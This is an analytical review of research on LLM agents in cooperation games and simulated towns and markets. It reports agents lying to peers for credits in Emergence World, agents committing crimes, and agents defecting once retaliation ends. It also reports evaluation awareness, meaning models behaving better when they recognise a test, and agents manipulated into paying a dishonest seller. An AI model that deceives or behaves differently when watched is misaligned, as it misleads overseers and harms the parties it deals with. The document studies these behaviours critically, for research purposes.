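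*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) kept the payoffs of four games fixed and changed the setting, for example from diplomacy between countries to a casual friendship. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the setting and showed little grasp of the strategic structure, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both. A result from a game about friends may therefore not carry over to agents that negotiate for two companies, even if the incentives are identical.

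GovSim is another example, since its three scenarios share the same mathematics but the models did better with fish than with sheep or factories. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because it involves only one quantity, while a shepherd has to track both sheep and grass. The story can therefore change how hard a problem is as well as how it feels. Curvo and colleagues added a version in which housemates have to clear away rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. This version keeps the mathematical structure but replaces the shared good with a shared nuisance.

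A robustness audit checks whether a result holds when the researcher varies the prompt, the model, the random seed and other design choices. Some behaviour survives such changes. Akata and colleagues reordered and renamed the options, switched between points, dollars and coins, and added cover stories, including a cooking competition and a joint project. GPT-4 went on choosing its preferred option in the game of football and ballet under every label and currency. Its unforgiving play in the Prisoner's Dilemma was nearly as stable, although two of the versions with coins produced more cooperation, which no existing theory would have predicted.

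In game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change any player's best choice. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10, and ran each version in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They report that cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs, and that changing the language sometimes had as large an effect as changing the model.

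The paper is inconsistent about which option is cooperative, so the direction of these changes is uncertain. The text treats Option A as defection, but the payoff table gives both players 6 points when both choose A and only 2 when both choose B, which would make A the cooperative option. If the table is right, the results have cooperation and defection reversed. The finding that stakes matter would still hold, but a claim that higher stakes make models more or less cooperative would be wrong.

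A company that sells the same assistant in Hanoi and London would want to know about the language effect, because testing only in English could mislead it about how the assistant behaves in Vietnamese.

### Models that recognise the game

The Prisoner's Dilemma has been a standard example since the 1950s, and language models' training data includes a great deal about it. A model that cooperates may be weighing its interests or repeating textbook material about players in its position. These explanations are hard to separate because of data leakage, the presence of an experiment or its known results in a model's training data.

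The sharpest dispute about this concerns the naming game. In May 2025, *Science Advances* published *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. A program repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population and asked each to pick a name from a short list. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents saw only their own past rounds. After enough rounds, the whole population used the same name, although no agent led the others and no name was better than another. This happened with versions of both Llama and Claude.

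Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. One is to the simulation's program, which, after a match, cuts each agent's list down to the matched name. This makes a later match on that name more likely, and Barrie and Törnberg call it trivial that the agents then choose it.

Their main objection is that the models' training data may already have taught them how the game turns out. To check, they gave 14 models the description of the game and asked each one ten times whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would turn out. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move was to repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might be forming a convention as people do, or they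 might be reproducing descriptions of people forming conventions, and the two would look the same from outside.

The original team responded in August with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They defend the shortened list as a standard part of the naming game, which researchers have used for years with both people and simple programs. They add that agreement within pairs can hinder agreement across a population. Suppose agents 1 and 2 settle on one name while agents 3 and 4 settle on another. If all four then repeat what worked, agents 1 and 3 will choose different names every time they meet, and the group will never agree.

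The same example weakens the case for leakage. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether the description involved one partner or a whole population, and every answer was one partner. A model following the textbook strategy for one partner would stick with its first successful choice, which would leave the population split. The populations converged, so the agents must have adjusted to what happened during play.

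The reply also points to results that a memorised ending would not explain. Agents that showed no preference between two names when tested alone favoured one of them as a population, and the strength of this bias differed between models. A small group of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention, even though a model following the textbook should have kept to the established name. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes switched conventions without such a group.

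The collective bias seems to me the hardest of these for the critics to explain.

A population of Llama agents could not have learned from any published paper which of two arbitrary names to prefer. The bias may come from small asymmetries in how a model responds to a history of successes and failures. A test without any history would not detect these asymmetries, and they would grow over many meetings. The overturned conventions are weaker evidence, because agents that simply follow their recent experience would produce them too.

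Neither side has shown where the agents' individual habits come from. Barrie and Törnberg showed that models can name the game when asked a leading question about social science, but not that they think of it while playing. Flint Ashery and colleagues showed that the agents were not reproducing an outcome they already knew. The result depends on each agent repeating what works and giving way after enough failures. The agents could have learned that habit from text about coordination games and still have organised themselves without a script.

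Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, since a model can still recognise its structure. They would prefer an entirely new game or control over the training data, but both are difficult to get. Another option is to hide the incentives in ordinary work, for instance by having programming agents choose names for the same files, and see whether the conventions form in the same way.

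Leakage of textbook games into training data is a serious problem for research that uses language models as stand-ins for people. It is less damaging for research on future agents, because those agents will also have been trained on the textbooks, and the effects of that training are part of what the research is studying. However, an agent that cooperates because it recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma may not recognise the same game in a dispute over a late delivery, which does not look like the textbook version.

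Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that models' knowledge of the literature affects some games more than others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. When the team informally questioned models about this game in early 2024, most replied that they had based their choices on the existing literature. This is less of a problem in the naming game, which has no correct name for a model to remember.

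Published experiments also become training data for later models. Papers describing GPT-4's refusal to forgive have been online since 2023, and the GovSim code is public. *MINDGAMES* released its games, about 243 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), partly so that others could train on them. A 2026 model that does well in GovSim may have better foresight than its predecessors, or it may have been trained on descriptions of the game. Repeating an old experiment on a new model is therefore not a clean measure of progress.

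Predictions about experiments that nobody has run avoid part of this problem, because the results cannot have been in the models' training data. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) first compared models with known human results and found that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human cooperation. It then used them to predict how people would behave in games outside the range already tested, and registered the predictions in advance. This tests whether a model can predict people, but not whether its own play in a game predicts how it will behave elsewhere.

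### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognize that it is being tested even when the game is new to it, which is called evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both the model and the people found tests easier to spot when they involved agents carrying out tasks.

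Those figures date from the middle of 2025, and more capable models may well do better. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one automated audit. This figure understates awareness if a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to such suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, so good conduct in a test can depend partly on recognising the test.

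Small games are among the easiest tests for a model to recognize, because hardly anyone outside a laboratory asks an assistant to play ten rounds of choosing between Option J and Option F. It is unclear how much this recognition changes a model's choices, or even in which direction. One model may cooperate more than it would at work, to appear well behaved. Another may treat the game as a puzzle with a right answer and collect as many points as it can, which would fit GPT-4's decision to exploit a partner whose moves it knew in advance. The second model might treat a real supplier more kindly than its score suggests.

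Researchers can test whether recognizing a game changes a model's choices by presenting the same incentives twice, once as an abstract game and once inside a realistic task with emails, documents and a client. If the choices match, recognition probably matters little. If they differ, the realistic version is the better guide to how the model would behave in practice, although a capable model may recognize the game there too.

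### People in the laboratory and outside it

Economists have argued over the same problem with human subjects. Levitt and List (2007) warned in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* that laboratory games may exaggerate how generous people are. Participants have chosen to take part, know that a researcher is watching, and make an unusual choice in an unusual setting, usually for small sums. Each of these can change what they do.

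One of their examples is List's work with sports card dealers. In a laboratory game, dealers who received a generous offer gave better cards in return. At a real trade show, where they did not know they were being studied, dealers from out of town did this much less. Local dealers, who could expect to meet their customers again, behaved better. Dealers in the market were largely protecting their reputations, rather than acting on the taste for fairness that the laboratory game seemed to show.

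Evaluation awareness in language models corresponds to scrutiny in human experiments, and framing effects correspond to the unusual setting. Selection works differently because people volunteer for experiments, whereas researchers choose which models to test. Companies choose which models to deploy and add their own instructions. An agent whose owner has told it to get the lowest price can play differently from the same model tested without that instruction.

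In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) tested whether people's behaviour in standard games helps explain their behaviour elsewhere. Participants played several games, were observed when they had a chance to help or give outside the games, and answered questions about their past behaviour. The games explained both the observed and the reported behaviour poorly. Their review of earlier studies also found mostly weak links.

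The link can be stronger when the game resembles the work. *A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) found that, among Brazilian fishers who depend on shared waters, those who contributed more in a public goods game also exploited their fishing grounds less in daily life. The fishers faced the same kind of dilemma in the game and at work, and they had years of experience with it.

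Researchers could run the equivalent study on AI agents by copying a deployed agent, with its instructions, tools and memory, giving the copy the game, and comparing its choices with the original's record at work. The comparison would show which games, if any, predict how that agent behaves at work. Researchers would need access to the records of the companies that run such agents, and the study would cover only the kinds of dispute those agents have already had.

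## Simulated societies and markets

A small game fixes who meets whom, what each player can do and when play ends. An open-ended simulation leaves more of this to the agents, which may talk, trade, form alliances or ignore one another for days. It looks more like the populations researchers worry about, but it also involves many more design choices, any of which can produce a striking result by itself.

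### Agents, a world and a clock

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed. In a rule-based agent model, the researcher writes down how every agent behaves. Thomas Schelling's model of around 1970 put two kinds of agents on a grid and moved any agent that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Segregated districts formed even though the rule allowed every agent to stay in a mixed one. The rule behind this pattern is easy to read, but so short a rule can rarely describe how people behave. Ye, Cao and colleagues explain in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) that researchers no longer have to write each social tendency by hand, because a language model can generate behaviour from a description in plain language.

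*Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, made this approach famous. The team filled a small virtual town, Smallville, with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character had a written description and a memory, a growing list of observations in plain English. Before a character acted, the program scored its memories by how recent, important and relevant they were, and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. From time to time, the model drew general conclusions from the memories and added them to the list. When the researchers gave one character the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, the characters spread the news in conversation, and five of the twelve invited turned up. The team mainly tested whether human raters found the characters believable, which is a lower standard than behaving as real townspeople would.

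In Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in 2023, each agent describes in ordinary language what it is trying to do, such as picking a lock. A game master, a role borrowed from tabletop role-playing games, decides what happens and tells each agent what it can see of the result. The game master is usually a language model, with some conventional code for things like money. The designer doesn't have to foresee every action, but the results depend partly on the game master's judgement. For example, if it lets most thefts succeed, stealing will be a good strategy for the agents.

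The designer also decides whether agents act at the same time or in turn, and how often each one acts. An agent that acts more often has more influence. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026), Li and Tao propose that researchers describe a simulation as a Markov game, in which the current state of the world and all the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. They add to this description who acts when and what each agent gets to see, which designers often leave to the software.

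For a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, organisers used Concordia to place entrants' agents among unfamiliar partners in situations such as choosing a pub with friends, haggling over a price, or deciding whether to join a strike. Smith and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation in new situations, and had particular trouble when they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm. Those skills matter most when cooperation is not in everybody's immediate interest. Because the entries date from 2024, the contest is better evidence about which skills to test than about what current agents lack.

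### A market of customers and businesses

Simulated markets are easier to evaluate than simulated towns because the researcher can work out what a good result would be. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research had 100 customer agents deal with 300 business agents. A customer agent received a request, such as one for certain dishes at a restaurant with certain amenities. It then searched the listings, messaged businesses, compared their offers and paid. The researchers had invented the customers' wishes and the businesses' prices, so they could compare each purchase with the best one available.

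The strongest models came close to the best result when the search function found the right businesses for them, but did worse when they had more options to sort through. All the models strongly preferred the first offer they received. The team estimates that this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Some models were also manipulated into sending every payment to a dishonest seller, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

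If real customers' agents shared the preference for first offers, businesses would have reason to compete on speed and neglect quality. The size of the effect depends on the marketplace as well as the agents. A platform could remove the reward for speed by collecting all offers for a minute and then showing them together, although agents might then favour whichever offer was at the top. Li and Tao similarly note that, in simulations generally, the same population can produce quite different outcomes under different voting rules, pricing mechanisms or recommendation systems. Economists can check simulations of pricing algorithms against real petrol stations, but there was no large market of haggling AI agents to compare this simulation with.

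### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a start-up that builds AI applications for businesses, ran one of the most widely reported simulations of 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a virtual town with more than 40 places and over 120 tools, for actions ranging from writing a blog to setting fire to a building. Ten agents lived in each town for 15 days. They steadily lost energy, died if it ran out, and had to spend credits to recharge. They earned credits by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also propose laws, which needed 70 per cent approval. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime counts below come from the company's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

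| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
| All four | 3 | 352 |

Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democracy and contrasted it with the Grok town, which went extinct. Akkil and colleagues reject reading the table as a ranking of the models' characters. They ran each configuration "several times", without giving the number, and published one representative run of each. They add that the general outcome was the same every time. Suppose "several" means three and the Grok town collapsed in all three runs. Even if the true chance of collapse were only 37 per cent, three collapses in three runs would happen about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The ten agents in a town are not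 separate observations either, since one fight can draw in the others.

The models were also unevenly matched. Gemini, Grok and GPT were small or fast versions, and Grok ran without its reasoning mode, whereas Claude Sonnet is a mid-range Anthropic model.

The town's design gave the agents reasons to misbehave. Each agent had a need called influence, and its instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, followed by a note that violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict". Every agent's instructions also began with the statement that it was an AI living in Emergence World, so a model could reasonably have treated arson as a move in a game. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. The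 models' different responses to the same temptations are informative, but the number of crimes is weak evidence of how often these models would do harm in an office.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Their log of the Grok town fits this explanation poorly, because the fighting began within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

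A low crime count did not always mean good conduct. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes because they did very little of anything, including what they needed to survive. In the Claude town, agents told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down without help, when according to the records they still had some. The team confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, although one lie sent to five agents counted as five. The town was a democracy with little debate, and 98 per cent of its 332 votes were in favour.

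Lies were hard to identify. A language model read all the logged actions and flagged the suspicious ones, and the team checked these against the records. In the mixed town, the model flagged 28 messages as deceptive, but the team could confirm only 12. The model sometimes labeled a true report of someone else's theft as a fabrication.

The study claims that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Violations made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town, but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. The difference could also be due to roles, because the three Grok agents in the mixed town held only three of the ten roles. Claude agents committed no violations in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. Emergence AI writes that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics", but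 all three violations came from one agent, which threatened a neighbour and stole from it twice after that neighbour had twice burned down the agent's home. Agents running on the same model also behaved differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 violations, and the third committed three.

Akkil and colleagues give that total of 237, but the company gives 352. They also give the number of fires set by one agent as 28 in one place and 56 in another. According to the company, crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the deaths are a simpler explanation.

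The company ends its account by calling for formally verified safety architectures, which use mathematical proof to rule out certain actions. None of the towns had such an architecture, so the study cannot show whether one would have helped.

In September 2026 the company reported a second experiment, which ran seven identical towns for 16 days. Its researchers introduced phishing attacks and misinformation into the towns. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, relays that agents accepted false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley, writing for Bloomberg, quotes no scientist from outside the company. To attribute the agents' behaviour to the attacks, the researchers would need several towns with attacks and several without. Li and Tao warn about simulations in general that readers can easily overlook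 how much the results vary when researchers present a few selected runs.

### Standing in for people or for future agents

Social scientists use AI agents as cheap substitutes for human participants, while safety researchers use current agents to stand in for more advanced future ones. Both groups can use the same software, but their studies can go wrong in different ways.

A simulation of people fails if the agents do not decide as people would. A model may fill out the description of a farmer or a voter with stereotypes, or the experiment's result may have leaked into its training data. Developers also train models to be helpful assistants, which may make the agents more alike than people are.

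None of this matters directly to a study of future AI agents, because a purchasing agent does not need to resemble a human buyer. Such a study fails if future agents differ from today's in ways that change the result, or if the simulated setting leaves out something important. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the whole system, including the messaging software, shared databases, access controls and guardrails around the agents. Emergence World tested real AI agents, but they had homes, flirted and could punch one another, and few companies will deploy agents like that. Words such as "crime" and "democracy" make this difference easy to overlook. *Emergent Behavior in Multi-LLM Systems* (2026), a textbook chapter, aims to teach readers to question such concepts when researchers borrow them from human life.

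Agents can match human results as a group and still differ greatly from people as individuals. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large experiment in which people had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They replaced the people with language-model agents, 625 on a regular grid and 604 in a less regular network. Of nine models, they chose the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4. Its agents, like the people, cooperated less after the early rounds and then settled at a steady level. Choosing the best of nine models makes some such agreement likely, so comparing individuals is the more demanding test.

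On the grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average and the agents in 29 per cent. People also varied more from one another, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7 for the agents. The agents responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data, but did not correct this difference in responses.

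The missing variety matters when someone wants to change the outcome. For example, 100 players might cooperate 40 per cent of the time overall. If every player cooperates at that rate, excluding the ten least cooperative changes nothing. If 40 players always cooperate and 60 never do, excluding ten of the 60 raises the rate to 44 per cent. Researchers can't predict which of these will happen from a simulation that gets only the average right.

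### Changes that should make no difference

Ye and colleagues looked for results that depend on details that no theory covers. They had GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. Pairs of agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each condition had 30 runs, so the large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had little effect.

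Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Showing each agent ten posts at a time instead of five strengthened the echo chambers, while giving agents a longer memory made no clear difference. Putting supporters of regulation in the best-connected positions also strengthened the echo chambers, but they do not count this as a flaw, because real networks differ in who is well connected. A result that depends on such a feature may still hold within limits, but if it depends on the layout of a prompt, it probably reflects the software more than society.

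In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran similar checks on a larger scale, with 12 models, 9,115 runs and five kinds of game for which human results exist. Eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round of a public goods game, but none matched them at the end. Changes to presentation alone altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to content, such as a more selfish persona, altered it in 56 of 111. In one model, listing the two possible actions in reverse order lowered cooperation by 58 points.

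One of the checks overturned Bin Tareaf's own explanation of a result in a naming game. Agents had seemed to settle on a shared name without negotiating, but they had all seen the ten possible names in the same order. When each agent received the list in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may be steadier.

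Sensitivity to bullet points is an error in a simulation of people, because reformatting a description of someone doesn't make that person less cooperative. But it is a finding about AI agents, since a company may well write its agents' instructions as a bulleted list, and those agents might then behave differently from the ones tested.

### Promising method or premature science?

Anthis and colleagues make the optimistic case in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They identify five problems: too little variety, bias, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, humanlike answers produced by unhuman processes, and poor generalisation to new situations. They think all five can be addressed, for instance by giving models richer descriptions of people or training them further on social science data. In the meantime, they see simulations as useful for pilot studies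 and exploration.

In a critical review the same year, Larooij and Törnberg argued that language models do not solve the old difficulties of agent-based modelling. Researchers already struggled to validate models whose rules they had written themselves. As Ye and colleagues summarise the review, language models may make agents more realistic, but they also add cultural bias, random variation, sensitivity to prompts and inner workings that nobody can inspect.

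Li and Tao argue that simulations often leave out the environment. Many consist mainly of agents exchanging messages, although much of what people do depends on prices, laws and what a platform shows them. Suppose a social media company wants to know what would happen if it stopped promoting angry posts. A simulation without a ranking system can represent this change only by telling the agents about it in a prompt, which is different from changing the posts they see.

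The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ye and colleagues distinguish claims that explore a possibility, claims about what causes an outcome, and claims about what a policy would do, and they ask for stronger checks at each step. The pilot studies that Anthis and colleagues recommend are exploratory. Bin Tareaf concludes that current simulations support only exploratory claims, and the evidence on individual behaviour and prompt layout suggests the same. It is still unclear whether better models will soon support claims about causes or policies.

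Exploratory simulations are useful in safety research because they can reveal possible failures. If simulated agents invent a way to cheat their customers, the developer learns that those agents can fail in this way and can look for the same failure elsewhere. The developer learns much less from a simulation in which no agent cheats.

Checking a result thoroughly can take a huge number of runs. Ye and colleagues list 13 kinds of design choice that can affect a result. With two options for each, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and running each combination 30 times with four models would take about 983,000 runs. Changing one choice at a time requires only 14 combinations and 1,680 runs, but it misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim being tested. Even that is difficult when each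 run lasts 15 days, as in Emergence World.

### What would justify a safety factor

Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor so that simulated failure rates can be used despite such doubts, but they give no method for calculating it. Bridge engineers can base their safety factor on how much the strength of steel varies and how earlier bridges have held up. The equivalent for AI agents would be a record of systems' measured failure rates both in simulation and in use.

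Dividing the rate in use by the simulated rate gives one ratio for each system. If a new system resembles *k* earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *k* + 1, so the chance that it exceeds every earlier ratio is 1/(*k* + 1). With 19 earlier systems, multiplying the new system's simulated rate by the largest earlier ratio would underestimate its rate in use one time in twenty. With four, it would do so one time in five. A company that deploys many similar customer-service agents could build up a record of these ratios, but none exists for large populations of highly capable agents with many principals.

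Existing simulations suggest that the factor may have to be large. The Grok agents' violation rate was more than ten times as high in their own town as in the mixed one, though both towns had the same rules and tools. A developer who had tested the agents only in the mixed town and multiplied the violation rate by ten would still have underestimated the rate in their own town.

A factor above one also assumes that the simulation understates the danger. A simulated town that offers its residents an arson tool may exaggerate it, in which case the factor should be below one. Developers would do better to estimate a separate factor for each kind of failure, since a simulation may predict misunderstandings between agents quite well but be useless for predicting theft.

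## Extrapolating to stronger agents and larger groups

A safety factor of this kind compares the same agents in a simulation and in use, so it does not cover agents more capable than any that exist, or populations of thousands when the study had five agents. For these, researchers have to extrapolate from weaker agents or smaller groups. Extrapolating to larger groups is better supported because some effects of group size follow from arithmetic, while nobody has a comparable theory of how cooperation changes with ability.

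### One game, many models

To see how cooperation changes with ability, researchers run the same game, with the same payoffs and prompts, on a series of models and compare how often each one cooperates. They can order the models by generation, size, or whether they are reasoning models, which developers train to work through many intermediate steps before answering. Extending the trend to a future model assumes that whatever has moved the cooperation rate so far will keep moving it in the same direction.

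Several studies from 2025 found that reasoning models cooperate less than other models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, every agent also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment with the same design. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and often justified this by noting that giving nothing maximised its own payoff.

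In the same study, however, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The last figure comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it does not fit a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested each model 100 times on a single round of the four-player game with a doubled pot.

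| Developer | Contributions without reasoning | Contributions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (the same model with extended thinking) |

In a single round, keeping the token is the equilibrium, so o1's play may only reflect a better understanding of the game than GPT-4o's. This explanation is weaker for the repeated game, where groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points over ten rounds and groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on them, but the group's total earnings fell as the number of o1 agents rose.

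Li and Shirado also tried to isolate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. They made GPT-4o work through up to 15 steps before choosing, and its cooperation rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent. Training cannot explain this drop, because the model stayed the same. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The steps may therefore have introduced a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

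### Trends in opposite directions

The decline does not hold across developers. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation among OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 39 (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6 (GPT-5 Mini). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 29 (Gemini 2.5) and then 57 (Gemini 3). A straight line through the three Google results would pass 100 per cent two generations later, so the increase cannot continue at that rate.

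Affonso's most striking figure is a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI, but it compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Among the Mini models, the fall is eightfold. GPT-5.4, a larger and later model, cooperated 48 per cent of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o Mini. Size seems to favour cooperation at Anthropic too, where the small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and the larger models about 70 per cent.

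Between model generations, developers usually change the training text, the human feedback and the rewarded tasks, as well as improving ability. Heavy training on mathematics might teach a model to treat a game as a problem with one right answer, while training on customer service might make it more accommodating. If ability and training change together, researchers cannot tell from the trend alone which of them changed the cooperation rate. Affonso found that the developer's identity explained more of the variation than size, reasoning or generation did, and concluded that training is the main cause. This is plausible, but the study did not vary the training itself.

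A cleaner experiment would train several versions of one open model that differ in only one respect. Researchers who can't afford that can vary one ability at a time. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, and even this one ability had different effects across models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw eighty, while Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in both conditions.

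An average cooperation rate may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models differed less from one another in overall cooperation rates than earlier models did, but that their choices depended more narrowly on the partner's strategy. A model that responds mainly to its partner's strategy can look friendly or hostile depending on which partners a researcher chooses.

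Coordination varies much less between models than cooperation does. Affonso's 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination games, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. It is therefore safer to predict that future agents will coordinate than that they will cooperate.

### Can findings survive a jump in ability?

A finding can remain true even when a particular numerical trend stops holding. In 2013, researchers discovered that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misread it. Networks have since gained many new abilities, but they still have this weakness, and the main partial remedy is still to include such images in training. The manipulated image that spread through Gu and colleagues' network of agents exploited the same weakness.

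Biology has a longer record of extrapolating from simple systems to complex ones. In the middle of the last century, a group of biologists studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought the viruses too simple to reveal much about complex organisms. Their work helped found molecular biology, and the essentials of later discoveries about how bacteria control their genes also applied to humans. AI researchers could similarly look for the mechanism behind a result and ask what could stop it from working in a stronger agent. For example, the temptation to free ride comes from the payoffs, so greater intelligence will not remove it.

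But the biologists could check their conclusions against larger organisms, which already existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of relying on trial and error to make advanced AI safe, argued in 2022 that the most dangerous problems will not appear in systems too weak to cause a disaster. An agent that cannot deceive its overseers provides little evidence of what it would do if it could. Developers therefore have to apply what they learn in safe conditions to dangerous ones, where many things may change at once and they may not get a second attempt after a failure. An agent with bad aims would also have a reason to cooperate while others could still punish it.

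Optimists can accept that measuring an agent's behaviour would not help if the agent were already much smarter than people and determined to deceive them. But they hope to notice a tendency to deceive earlier, while it is still weak and easy to study. That depends on whether recognisable early forms of the dangerous behaviour appear in agents that people can still control.

Both sides could cite one of Affonso's results. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth. In the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate, it never cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round, and GPT-4, in Akata and colleagues' earlier games, had not changed its play at the end. A researcher who extrapolated from Gemini's first nine rounds would have been wrong about the only round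 in which nothing enforced cooperation, which illustrates Yudkowsky's point. But a ten-round game was enough to expose the behaviour, and game theorists had described the strategy decades earlier. I think this favours the optimists on behaviour that agents have no reason to hide. The game would not expose an agent that recognised it as a test and cooperated in round ten for that reason.

### What a larger group does to the incentives

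When *n* players share a doubled pot, each contributor gets back 2/*n* of every token they put in. That is 0.5 in the four-player game and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The contributor's net loss per token therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.97, while the group as a whole still receives 2.

The higher cost matters less if the game repeats. If everyone again stops contributing for good after any lapse, contributing is worthwhile when the expected number of later rounds, *p*/(1 − *p*), is greater than the free rider's one-off gain of 1 − 2/*n*. The chance of another round, *p*, therefore never needs to exceed one half, however large the group. Accidents are a bigger problem, and the last column below assumes that each player forgets to contribute 1 per cent of the time.

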